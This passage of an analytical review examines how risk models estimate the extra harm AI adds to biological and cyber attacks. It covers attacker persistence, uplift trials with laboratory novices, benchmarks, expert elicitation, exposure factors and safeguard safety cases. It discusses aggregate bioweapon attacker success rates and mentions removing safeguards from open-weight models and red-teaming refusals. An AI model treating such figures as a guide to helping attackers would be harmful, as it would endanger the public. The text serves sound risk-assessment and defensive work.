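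Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that biological attacks do have a cliff of this kind when they use newly engineered agents that could cause a global catastrophe. In Montague's account, whether such an agent would spread depends far more on the surroundings it enters than on its design, so a developer has to test it and can't just calculate the answer. Each design change requires another round of testing, which can't begin until the results of the previous round are in. Montague estimates that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times as hard as the steps before it.

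Lone actors and very small groups could not afford such a programme, while states mostly avoid biological weapons because they have easier ways to make war. That leaves medium-sized ideological organisations, such as Aum Shinrikyo, as the most relevant threat. Montague doubts that AI will change this, because the obstacle is a lack of real-world data, which more computing power does not supply.

Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who, Montague says, argue that disgruntled students and amateur biologists are each a very small threat but collectively make up most of the danger. Sandberg and Nelson's abstract does not support that summary. It identifies highly powered actors as the likely perpetrators, with weaker ones overtaking them only as the number of steps falls. Montague may have been describing where that second result leads, since the paper also credits Sandberg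 and Nelson with observing that the early steps no longer need huge teams or budgets. Their abstract also already includes the point about the hardest step. The two papers are closer than the criticism suggests, and the remaining dispute is whether one step is so hard that better tools for the others make no difference.

Montague offers reasons but no measurements on that question, and the multiplier of tens of thousands or more is a judgement. The argument is also weaker for known pathogens, which Montague accepts are still dangerous, though less so than novel ones because doctors and officials already know how to respond. Righetti's lone attackers work with known viruses and do no such testing. The model accounts for this by giving a release only about a 20% chance of starting an epidemic. A reader persuaded by Montague would therefore lower that figure, and could do so without changing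 the number of people able to do the laboratory work.

### Sorting people by education

Nobody has measured the distribution of skill at making biological weapons. Degrees are easy to count, so Righetti uses the three education groups from the previous section and assigns each a single laboratory success rate. This rate is the share of people in the group who could produce a known virus in a working laboratory without police interference. Righetti notes that an analyst could instead group people by wealth or motivation.

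The specialists Righetti interviewed disagreed widely about these rates. Some thought even a laboratory biologist with a PhD would struggle outside their specialty, while others thought most novices could succeed with online materials. Righetti found only one earlier published estimate, in which 12 experts put the rates at 55–75% for highly skilled people and 0–5% for novices. The survey of experts and superforecasters implied about 11% for people with biology PhDs and 1% for people with STEM bachelor's degrees. Error rates from unrelated technical work gave 13% and 0.02%, which Righetti treats only as a rough check.

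The table shows the rates Righetti settled on, with 90% intervals, and the rates for the scenario with more capable AI. The last row is a conversion that assumes skill is normally distributed within each group.

| | Biology PhDs | STEM bachelors | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory success, baseline | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) | 0.05% (0.005–0.2%) in one table, 0.1% in another |
| Laboratory success, more capable AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
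| Implied fall in the threshold, in standard deviations | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.0 |

At baseline, people with bachelor's degrees outnumber those with PhDs by about 130 to one, but only by about seven to one among people who could do the laboratory work. Righetti concludes that experts account for a significant part of the risk today and that a technology that helps novices could add much more.

Setting a separate rate for each group also means guessing separately how much AI helps each one. The conversion shows that the scenario gives people with bachelor's degrees nearly twice the gain in skill that it gives PhDs. This may be right, since people with less training have more to learn from a tutor, but the comparison also depends on the shape of the distribution's tail. Under a normal distribution, if the "others" gained the same 1.1 standard deviations as people with bachelor's degrees, their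 rate would rise from 0.1% to 2.3%, or 4.7 million people instead of the scenario's 2 million. Under a power law, the elevenfold rise among people with bachelor's degrees would also apply to the others, bringing their rate to 1.1%, very close to the one Righetti chose.

A single success rate per group is also ambiguous. "1% of bachelors could succeed" may mean that one in a hundred has the ability and the rest never will, or that each of them has a 1% chance on any try. Both readings give the same first estimate, but they imply different success rates for people who keep trying and for people who have passed one stage and attempt the next.

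### How long people keep trying

Righetti looked for evidence on how soon would-be attackers give up, using case studies of bomb plots and of people who pursued biological agents, a dataset on how lone terrorists prepared, and the survey. In the case studies, roughly half of the plotters had spent at least three months preparing, and between 5% and 45% had spent a year. The survey's medians were lower, at about 35% for three months and 5% for a year, perhaps because making an epidemic weapon is more discouraging than making a bomb. Righetti checked these figures against how long people keep up diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions.

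Righetti estimates that, of those who put in the month of effort that counts as an attempt, 32% continue to three months (90% interval 20–60%), 16% to six months (7–40%), 8% to a year (2–30%) and 4% to two years (1–20%). As a rule of thumb, half of those still trying drop out each time the duration doubles.

The survey also asked how likely a bachelor's graduate would be to succeed in the laboratory after a given amount of effort. The median answers were 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. Multiplying each by the share of people who stop at that stage and adding the results reproduces the overall rate of about 1%, assuming people who stop before three months have no chance of success.

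| Effort before stopping | Share of those who start | Chance of laboratory success | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 months | 68% | taken as 0 | 0 |
| 3 to 6 months | 16% | 0.8% | 0.13 points |
| 6 to 12 months | 8% | 3.5% | 0.28 points |
| 12 months or more | 8% | 7% | 0.56 points |
| All | 100% | | about 1% |

Righetti calculates that 63% of the successes come from the 8% who last a year, and 85% come from everyone who lasts at least six months.

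An AI system that helped only the most persistent people would therefore have a limited effect. If it doubled their chance of success from 7% to 14% and did nothing for the others, the overall rate would rise from about 1% to 1.5%. To have a large effect, it would have to make success possible for people who now give up after three to six months. Righetti calls this a comparatively high bar for the technology.

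Speeding up the work can account for part of the rise to 11% in Righetti's scenario. By the rule of thumb, halving the time a task takes doubles the share of people who stay long enough to finish it, so cutting a job from a year to six months would keep 16% of starters instead of 8%. But if a year's effort gives only a 7% chance of success, even an AI system that let everyone make a year's progress in their first month could raise the overall success rate to at most 7%. Reaching 11% would also require helping people who would fail however long they tried, or giving those who continue past a year much better odds than 7%.

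Righetti's definition of that scenario has a related problem. It begins with an imagined trial in which AI enables an additional 10% of STEM bachelors to complete the laboratory task within three months, and the model then adds ten percentage points to the rate for the whole group. Trial volunteers may well stay for the full three months, but Righetti expects only 32% of attackers to do so. If those attackers gained ten points and the rest gained nothing, the rate for the whole group would rise by 3.2 points, to about 4%. Attackers who continued for longer might gain more than ten points, which would bring the group's increase somewhat closer to ten.

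The persistence figures have weaknesses too. Righetti applies the same persistence curve to all three groups, though PhDs may hold out longer because they expect to succeed. AI could also change the curve, because someone who gets a useful answer when they are stuck has less reason to give up. A person who would have stopped after three months may continue for six.

### Why success at one step predicts success at the next

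People who are persistent, talented or well funded are more likely to succeed both in the laboratory and at later steps. Someone who succeeds at one step is therefore more likely to succeed at the others, so an analyst who multiplies average success rates as if the steps were independent will usually underestimate the chance of completing all of them.

Suppose a tenth of a population is skilled and passes any step 90% of the time, while the other nine-tenths pass 10% of the time. The share of people who pass two steps is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 9%, whereas multiplying the average pass rate of 18% by itself gives only 3.2%. For five steps, the true share is 5.9%, about 300 times the 0.02% found by multiplying averages.

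The error arises because the first step changes who is left. Half of those who pass it are skilled, compared with a tenth of those who attempted it, so their pass rate at the second step is 50%. The right calculation multiplies the chance of passing the first step by the chance of passing the second *given* that the person has passed the first:

P(both) = P(first) × P(second | first)

Righetti mentions the problem in one of the checks on laboratory success. A surgeon who has done ten operations well is probably better than average, and so more likely to do the eleventh well. Suppose a procedure has 14 hard steps and people fail each of them 3% of the time, as in a study of surgical errors. If each failure is independent, the chance of completing the procedure is 65%. At the other extreme, if 3% of people always fail and everyone else never does, the chance is 97%.

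Sandberg and Nelson avoid this mistake when they multiply across steps, because they treat the steps as independent only for actors of the same power. In the three-class example above, the average actor passes a step about 10% of the time. An analyst who applied that average to a chain of ten steps would predict 0.0002 successes among a million actors, but the table shows 416.

The largest correction of this kind in Righetti's model is to the chance of operational success, meaning that someone who can do the laboratory work also overcomes the obstacles outside a well-run laboratory, such as setting up in secret and escaping detection. Several sources suggest this chance is about 20% for attackers in general. In the CBRN database, for instance, 10 of the 48 individuals who pursued biological agents obtained them. Reviewers of an early draft pointed out that a novice who had succeeded in the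 laboratory would be more capable than most novices. Righetti therefore raised the figure by judgement, without a formal correlation parameter, but said no such adjustment is warranted if laboratory success is mostly luck.

The size of the adjustment is unclear because Righetti gives three different values for novices: 50% in the text, 26% in the detailed table and 33% in the summary. If 1% of 20 million people with bachelor's degrees can do the laboratory work, that is 200,000 people, of whom 100,000, 52,000 or 66,000 respectively could also manage the rest. Dividing people by education removes some of the correlation, since people with PhDs are given a higher success rate at both stages, but talent and determination still vary widely among people with the same degree.

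Correlation also affects estimates of what AI adds. In the population with a skilled tenth, suppose AI raises the less skilled people's chance at the first step from 10% to 30% and does nothing for the second. The share who pass the first step doubles from 18% to 36%, but the share who pass both rises only from 9% to 10.8%. The additional people who pass the first step are all less skilled, and most of them fail the second, so the pass rate there drops from 50% to 30%. An analyst who kept that rate at 50% would expect 18% to pass both.

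Righetti's summary keeps novices' operational success rate at 33% while AI raises the laboratory success rate of people with bachelor's degrees from 1% to 11%. The additional 10% are presumably less exceptional than the original 1%, which should lower the operational rate. But the scenario also assumes that AI helps with operational planning, which should raise it. A constant rate is right only if these two effects roughly cancel, and the scenario's total of 981,000 capable actors, eleven times the baseline, depends on that rate.

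## Turning test results into a change in success probability

Estimators combine test results with assumptions to get a success probability, because nobody can run real attacks with and without AI to see how often they succeed. The results come from randomised trials that compare people with and without AI, *benchmarks* (fixed sets of questions or tasks that AI systems usually attempt alone), and simulated attacks.

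### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran their trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks' experience with the main laboratory techniques, and 81% were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet with AI. After safety training and a four-hour course on using AI, everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, but they received no other instruction. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. These initially included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended.

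The main measure was completion of three tasks that stand in for making a virus from its known genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The completion rate was 6.6% in the internet group (95% interval 2.8% to 14.5%) and 5.2% in the AI group (95% interval 2.0% to 12.6%). The ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's was 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62).

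The AI group did better on most other measures. Chance alone would produce a lead as large as their 13.5 percentage points at growing cells about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant, although leaving out those who dropped out can unbalance the groups. AI users also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. These results matter for a model in which some attackers keep trying for a year, because someone further along after eight weeks may be closer to finishing after twelve.

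Most experts had expected AI to help more. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters before the results came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast success rate for the three tasks was 12% without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were the closest, at 8% and 16%. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% and 40.4%, and chose a sample size that would detect a gain that large.

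### How many people a trial needs

The number of participants needed to detect a gain depends on the success rate without AI (p₁) and with it (p₂). For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, the standard approximation is:

people per arm ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For a rise from 1% to 2%, this gives 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001, or about 2,300 people per arm. The last column of the table assumes that only the success rate changes.

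| Success rate without AI | With AI | People needed per arm | Group's expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 | doubles |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 | doubles |
| 5% | 10% | 430 | doubles |
| 20% | 40% | 80 | doubles |
| 1% | 11% | 85 | rises 11-fold |

If the true success rates had been 1% and 2%, only two or three people in Hong and colleagues' trial would have succeeded, and the chance of a significant result would have been about 1%. A trial of that size is well suited to detecting an increase like the one from 1% to 11% in Righetti's scenario, but it will almost always miss a gain that only doubles the harm.

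Larger trials would be expensive. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that this one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. At the same cost per participant, a 4,600-person trial would cost about $57 million. The actual cost would be lower because most of the costs are fixed, according to METR, but recruiting and supervising that many beginners in a laboratory would still be a very large project.

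### What the null result rules out

The 95% interval for the difference in success rate on the three-task sequence runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. So for these volunteers, these tasks and the models of mid-2025, the trial is good evidence against a gain of 10 points, the size Righetti assumes. It is consistent with a gain of 5 points, which would raise the internet group's rate by three-quarters, and provides almost no evidence for or against a gain of 1 point.

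By pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made completing the three-task sequence 1.32 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that the effect was positive. Because expected harm is an average, a modeller can use that whole range, and should not enter zero just because the result was not statistically significant. Entering zero would mean assuming no added harm when the evidence weakly suggests some.

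Why the beginners failed also affects what the trial implies about newer models. They may have lacked *tacit knowledge*, which comes only from practice and which better AI advice would not supply. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested this explanation against participants' notebooks and AI conversations. In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces and the right method on a computer before starting lab work. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials as choosing correctly, but many of the 56 had ordered several pieces, only some of them right. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did.

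The success rate at the laboratory bench was therefore about 41% (12 of 29), compared with 21% (12 of 56) on the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. If better advice had led all 60 people to the right choice and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task. That estimate is probably too high, because the 29 who chose correctly despite poor advice were probably more able than the rest. Still, it suggests that better AI models could considerably raise the completion rate for this task even if no one's manual skills improved.

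### Later and smaller trials

The models in the trial are now old. METR notes that companies launched four new frontier models during the trial, and developers have since released successors such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A laboratory trial takes months, while a company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. METR suggests running large trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker tests. It adds that this works only if a company can tighten safeguards after release, which it cannot do for a model that people have already downloaded.

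Most other human trials have been smaller or have involved no laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several, including inconclusive laboratory tests with eight and ten participants. In November 2026, the AI company Reflection described a trial in which beginners wrote a plan for reconstructing a virus, with help from either an early version of its own Beam model or an existing model, Kimi K3. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and participants did no laboratory work. Because the baseline was Kimi K3, the trial measures only what Beam adds for attackers who already have that model.

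Gains tend to look larger when the task can be completed on a computer. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports the UK AI Security Institute's finding that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the 4.16-fold gain in accuracy came from a low base. A commentary, *Novice Uplift?*, gives the success rates as about 5% without AI and 17% with it.

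### From volunteers to attackers

Even a large and precise trial would only measure how well volunteers do at a set of tasks. To use the result in a risk model, an analyst has to assume how it would differ for attackers. Some differences suggest that the success rates Hong and colleagues measured are higher than attackers would achieve. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and let participants do the tasks separately rather than as one process. Participants also didn't have to work in secret.

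The trial's success rates, or its measured gain from AI, may be too low for a determined attacker, who may continue for longer than eight weeks and learn to use AI better. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the AI to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But practice with AI may matter less than it seems, since participants who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

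Attackers may also start with more skill than trial participants. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. If so, a trial with beginners would underestimate the gain for those closest to the skill threshold. Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI gave more help to the more experienced participants, but they could check this only for the task of growing cells, and nobody in the trial had much experience.

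Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to do the whole conversion from test results to probability themselves. They first estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. They then imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group completed the three tasks and only 5% of the internet group did. This fivefold gain in the laboratory raised the median forecast to 0.7%, a little more than double.

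The risk should rise less than the trial result because beginners are only one source of it. The forecast also includes laboratory accidents and attacks by experts, who gain less from help with basic techniques. If half of the original 0.3% came from accidents and that part did not change, the risk from attacks would have risen from 0.15% to 0.55%, almost fourfold. The forecasts also varied widely. At the start, a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more. When they learned the actual trial results, the median fell only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%.

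### Biology benchmarks and their limits

Benchmarks are much quicker to run than trials, and researchers can use the same one on every new model. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, covers the biological tests of eight AI companies. Benchmarks made up about 40% of the tests that Anthropic reported, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

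Their main criticism is that these benchmarks *saturate*, meaning that models soon score close to the maximum, even though the questions leave out much of what makes real laboratory work hard. A model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to be much help with that work, but a high score does not show that a model would help much. Once every new model scores near the top, the benchmark also cannot show how much more the latest one would help.

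Ho and Berg considered the Virology Capabilities Test the most informative of the common benchmarks. It tests the ability to fix problems in laboratory work, and expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the experts, according to METR, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has since reported that an unreleased model beat all of them. Yet in Hong and colleagues' trial, beginners with access to o3 and other leading models completed the three tasks no more often than those without AI.

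*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), used a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model together. It found that many tasks no longer distinguish between models and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult ones. Removing the easy questions would make a benchmark better at ranking models, but a risk modeller still wouldn't know how a model's rank relates to an attacker's chance of success.

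Companies also publish other kinds of tests, but Ho and Berg found many of the descriptions too vague to interpret. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported a planning trial in which the internet group scored 25%, and a fivefold gain would have counted as significant additional risk. Five times 25% is 125%, which is impossible if the scale ends at 100%, but Anthropic did not say where the scale ends.

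Critics of the idea that AI raises biological risk point to physical skill and laboratory access, two obstacles that the tests mostly leave out. Ho and Berg took both seriously but thought critics might overstate them, since many people already have access to laboratories. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), arguing that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. The trial partly supports them, because more than half of the beginners without AI learned to grow cells, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be harder. But very few completed all three tasks. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons but could not rule it out, and that Anthropic was largely justified in adding precautions.

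Newer benchmarks try to include more of the difficulty of real work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) contains 20 tasks built from the records of real drug discovery and genomics projects. In each task, an AI agent sees the results up to a certain date and has to choose the next experiment, and the researchers compare its choice with the laboratory's. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted past results well but rarely chose the right next step, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. A user who can supply such hints would get more out of the models than the score implies. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a new benchmark of 100 routine tasks with raw laboratory data. One reason OpenAI gives for it is that tests based on figures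 chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results.

Someone still has to estimate how a higher score on such a test would change an attacker's probability of success, because a score of 41% does not mean a 41% chance of achieving anything the attacker wants.

### Asking experts what a score means

Murray and colleagues, many of them at the research organisation SaferAI, put this question to experts. They considered more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected most, often because they consisted of multiple-choice questions or relied on an AI model to grade the answers. The two they kept were Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench contains 40 hacking puzzles from competitions and measures each puzzle's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards.

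The researchers ordered the tasks by difficulty and described an AI system by the hardest one it could solve. They chose five tasks from each benchmark as levels on a scale. Then they linked each factor in one of their models, which describes a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company, to one of the benchmarks. They asked what value the factor would have if an AI system could solve every task up to a given level.

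With ten factors and five levels, each expert had to give about 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine answered alone, discussed their reasons in an online workshop and then answered again, a procedure known as a *Delphi* study.

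For the success probability, the experts estimated the chance of completing each step of the attack given that the attacker had completed the one before. Multiplying the answers gives:

P(success | B) = P(step 1 | B) × P(step 2 | step 1, B) × … × P(step n | step n − 1, B)

where B is the benchmark level. Small gains compound here too. In an invented attack with seven steps, raising the chance at each step from 80% to 85% would raise the chance of completing all seven from 21% to 32%.

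In this method, the benchmark provides only a position on a scale. Experts judge what that position means for a real attack, so the result can be no better than their judgement. The scale also has weaknesses. A puzzle can take a long time because it is tedious rather than hard, and neither benchmark covers skills such as deceiving people. For steps that depend on those skills, Murray and colleagues assumed that progress on the two benchmarks gives some indication of progress elsewhere.

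Some of the experts' answers suggest that the task was difficult. One expert's estimate for a factor with AI was a third of their estimate without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of difficulty. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group average, as they should if they treat disagreement as a reason for doubt. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts and averaged 0.38. It measures only consistency with the group, and the whole group could be wrong.

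Making thousands of estimates for nine models would have taken far too much of the experts' time, so Murray and colleagues also had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented experts with different backgrounds. They told it the baseline value and the hardest task the hypothetical AI system could solve, and asked it to reason through the steps before giving an estimate and a range. A human expert then reviewed the answers for implausible values.

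For the ransomware model, the researchers could compare the simulated experts' answers with those of the human experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human ones and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower, by as much as 70%. Their answers also varied less than the humans' did, which may only mean that five versions of one AI model are less diverse than nine people. They sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI system than from a weaker one, even though the researchers had told them that the more capable system could do everything the weaker one could.

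The disagreement about quantities matters much more for the total than the agreement about probabilities. If the simulated experts were 6% too low at each of seven steps, the success probability would be about a third too low. If they were 70% too low on each of three quantities (the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage), expected harm would be too low by a factor of 37. In the actual comparison, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times as high as the simulated experts' estimates. Nobody yet knows which set is closer to the truth, but the other eight models rely on simulated experts alone, so their results may be too low.

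Experts can also estimate the resources an attack requires instead of its probability of success. Murray and colleagues describe a study by Mikel Rodriguez and others (2025) that used more than 12,000 real incidents to find the bottlenecks in cyberattacks, meaning steps that take at least a tenth of the attacker's total resources. The study then measured how much AI reduced the resources needed for those steps. Resource use may be easier to measure than rare successes. But an attacker who saves time might use it for more attempts, better attempts or neither, so a modeller would need a further assumption to turn the saving into a change in success probability.

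### Simulated attacks

In a simulated attack, an AI system, or a person using one, attempts several steps in a row against a practice target, such as a copy of a company's network. This avoids one weakness of multiplying separate estimates for each step, since anyone who reaches the second step has passed the first. An AI agent can attack the same network thousands of times, so it is feasible to do the 2,300 runs needed to tell a 1% success rate from a 2% one.

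Those runs would give a precise success rate for one network, but real networks vary. Murray and colleagues decided against building their models around a single typical network for this reason. An analyst would have to divide real targets into kinds, estimate how often attackers go after each, and multiply by the chance that defenders fail to stop them:

success probability = the sum, over all kinds of target, of (share of attempts × success rate in simulation × chance that defenders fail to stop the attack)

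Suppose AI raises the success rate of attacks on a simulated network from 10% to 50%, a gain of 40 percentage points. If only 5% of real attempts are against networks like it, and AI makes no difference to the rest, the overall gain is 2 points. If the simulation had no live defenders, and defenders of real networks would stop three-quarters of the attacks that succeeded in it, the gain falls to half a point. But attackers can choose their targets, and if half of their attempts were against such networks, the gain would be 5 points even with defenders. Only the 10% and the 50% come from the simulation. The other figures have to come from incident records or expert judgement.

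Tests in which an AI agent works alone also leave out the attacker. Someone with little skill may give poor instructions, while a professional may step in whenever the agent gets stuck. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned a study of people to learn more about this. According to RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), there was little evidence on how the growing risk is spread across attackers of different ability, particularly those below expert level. A single score for an AI agent cannot provide that evidence for a risk model that assigns each group of attackers its own success probability.

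## How access and safeguards change the number of people helped

An AI model adds to the danger from an attacker only if the attacker can use it and could not get equally good help elsewhere. Most trials bypass the first condition, because researchers give participants the model, often without its safety filters. They settle the second by choosing a comparison group. A risk model has to put both back in. For each group of actors:

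added harm = attempts × share of attempts that get help from the model × (success probability with the model − success probability with the best alternative) × severity

In the rare attack from the first section, an AI model raised the success probability from 0.1% to 0.2% and added 2,000 expected deaths a year. If safeguards kept the model from three-quarters of the attackers, it would add 500 expected deaths a year. If the remaining quarter could have reached 0.15% with another company's model, the first model would add 250.

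### The exposure factor

Anterola and colleagues represent access with a single multiplier, the *exposure factor* (they call it an exposure scalar). It is the harm a model adds under a given form of release, divided by the harm it would add through a public API, an online service that lets anyone send requests to a model on the company's servers. A public API therefore has a factor of 1. Restricted access has a factor below 1. A model with open weights, which anyone can download, can have a factor above 1 because users can copy it, retrain it and remove its safeguards.

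Apart from the 1, the values have little evidence behind them. Anterola and colleagues call them "uncited author priors", meaning their own judgements. To replace them, an auditor would need to measure how often identity checks accept the wrong people, how often users get past refusals and monitoring, and how often outsiders take over accounts or steal models. Some of those figures may not be public.

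The calculation can also start from an acceptable level of harm and find the exposure a company would have to achieve. For a model with the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026, the exposure factor would have to fall to about 1.5% to keep added cyber harm below $1 billion a year, or to 0.74% to keep it below $500 million. Anterola and colleagues offer these figures as targets for an audit and do not claim that any existing scheme meets them. They conclude that only internal use clearly passes, though access for vetted customers might also pass.

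The factor should multiply only the added harm. Anterola and colleagues' notation leaves this unclear, because the symbol they multiply by the factor elsewhere means all the harm in a world with AI, including crimes that would have happened anyway. If the factor applied to all of that harm, a factor of 1.5% would mean that a restricted release eliminated nearly all existing cybercrime.

The exposure factor also depends on how much each attacker gains from the model, so it can differ from the share of attackers who get through. Suppose a model would raise the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points for each of 900 unskilled attackers and by a full point for each of 100 skilled ones. With open access, it adds 1.9 expected successes. If safeguards stop 95% of the unskilled attackers but only half of the skilled ones, 95 of the 1,000 attackers, or 9.5%, still get help. The model then adds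 0.545 expected successes, which is 29% of the open-access figure, so the exposure factor is 29%. A company that measured only how many people its safeguards stopped would underestimate the remaining added successes by a factor of three. Anterola and colleagues partly allow for this by letting the factor differ between types of attack.

### Safeguards as a cost in time

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) try to calculate the effect of safeguards instead of assuming it. Their paper, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, presents a *safety case* (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) for an invented developer whose assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. They treat safeguards as increasing the time an attacker needs, and estimate how many attackers would still have enough time to succeed.

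The developer first estimates the expected number of attempts a year, the damage per success and how long attackers are willing to keep trying. An attempt here means more than two weeks of effort by someone with little experience and less than $30,000. Experts then draw curves for the chance of success after a given amount of time, one without the assistant and one with an assistant that has no safeguards. Finally, the developer pays a *red team*, people who try to defeat the safeguards, and records how much time they spend for each request they get answered. That delay shifts the second curve:

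success after (working time + time lost to safeguards), with safeguards = success after the same working time, without safeguards

The developer averages each curve over the time attackers are willing to spend, then multiplies that average by the number of attempts and the damage. The added harm is the result with the protected assistant minus the result with no assistant.

The table shows an invented case with two attempts a year and 10,000 deaths per success. The safeguards double the time any piece of work takes, so an actor gets as much done in six months with the protected assistant as in three months without safeguards. Six weeks with the unprotected assistant gives no chance of success.

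| Time invested | Share of attackers | No assistant | Assistant without safeguards | Assistant with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 6 months | 30% | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| 12 months | 20% | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| Average success probability | | 0.55% | 3.7% | 1.1% |
| Expected deaths a year | | 110 | 740 | 220 |

Without safeguards, the assistant adds 630 expected deaths a year, and with them it adds 110. The safeguards therefore remove 83% of the added harm, leaving an exposure factor of 17%. They do this even though anyone can still reach the assistant, because half of the attackers give up before the extra effort produces results.

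The equations need two corrections. As printed, the formula for the world without the assistant uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant. This must be a mistake, because the definitions provide a separate curve for this case and the printed version could never show any added harm. The second problem is that, when safeguards are very strong, the equations can show the assistant saving lives. If safeguards quadrupled the time in the example, a year's effort would give a 1% chance of success, compared with 2% without the assistant. Expected deaths would be 40 a year, 70 fewer than without the assistant. A cautious developer should assume that attackers would return to other methods, although some might waste their time on the assistant. The chance of success with safeguards should therefore never fall below the chance without the assistant.

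Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They list six assumptions and say that some are false, but that a developer can adjust all of them to be cautious. One is that the number of attempts stays fixed, which leaves out people who try only because the assistant makes success look more likely. Another is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes.

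The time-based approach works best when an attacker needs a lot of help over a long period. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 assumed that non-experts would need dozens of queries over weeks or months, although Anthropic could not confidently rule out that a single session could provide a useful plan. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the next edition, thinks one conversation could matter a lot, since an attacker may be stuck on only one or two problems. If three answers were enough and safeguards delayed each by a day, a year-long project would take three days longer. Clymer and colleagues accept that their argument is hard to make for harms that take only a few requests.

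Slow attacks also give a developer time to react. Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which all safeguards suddenly stopped working. New attempts took months to complete, so the yearly risk did not jump immediately. With their example settings, it crossed the acceptable limit after three months. A developer who noticed the failure and restored the safeguards or restricted access within one month would stay under the limit.

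### The choice of counterfactual

Companies compare their models against different baselines. Anterola and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks uses a world without generative AI as the baseline, while OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks don't specify one. For biological threats, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline.

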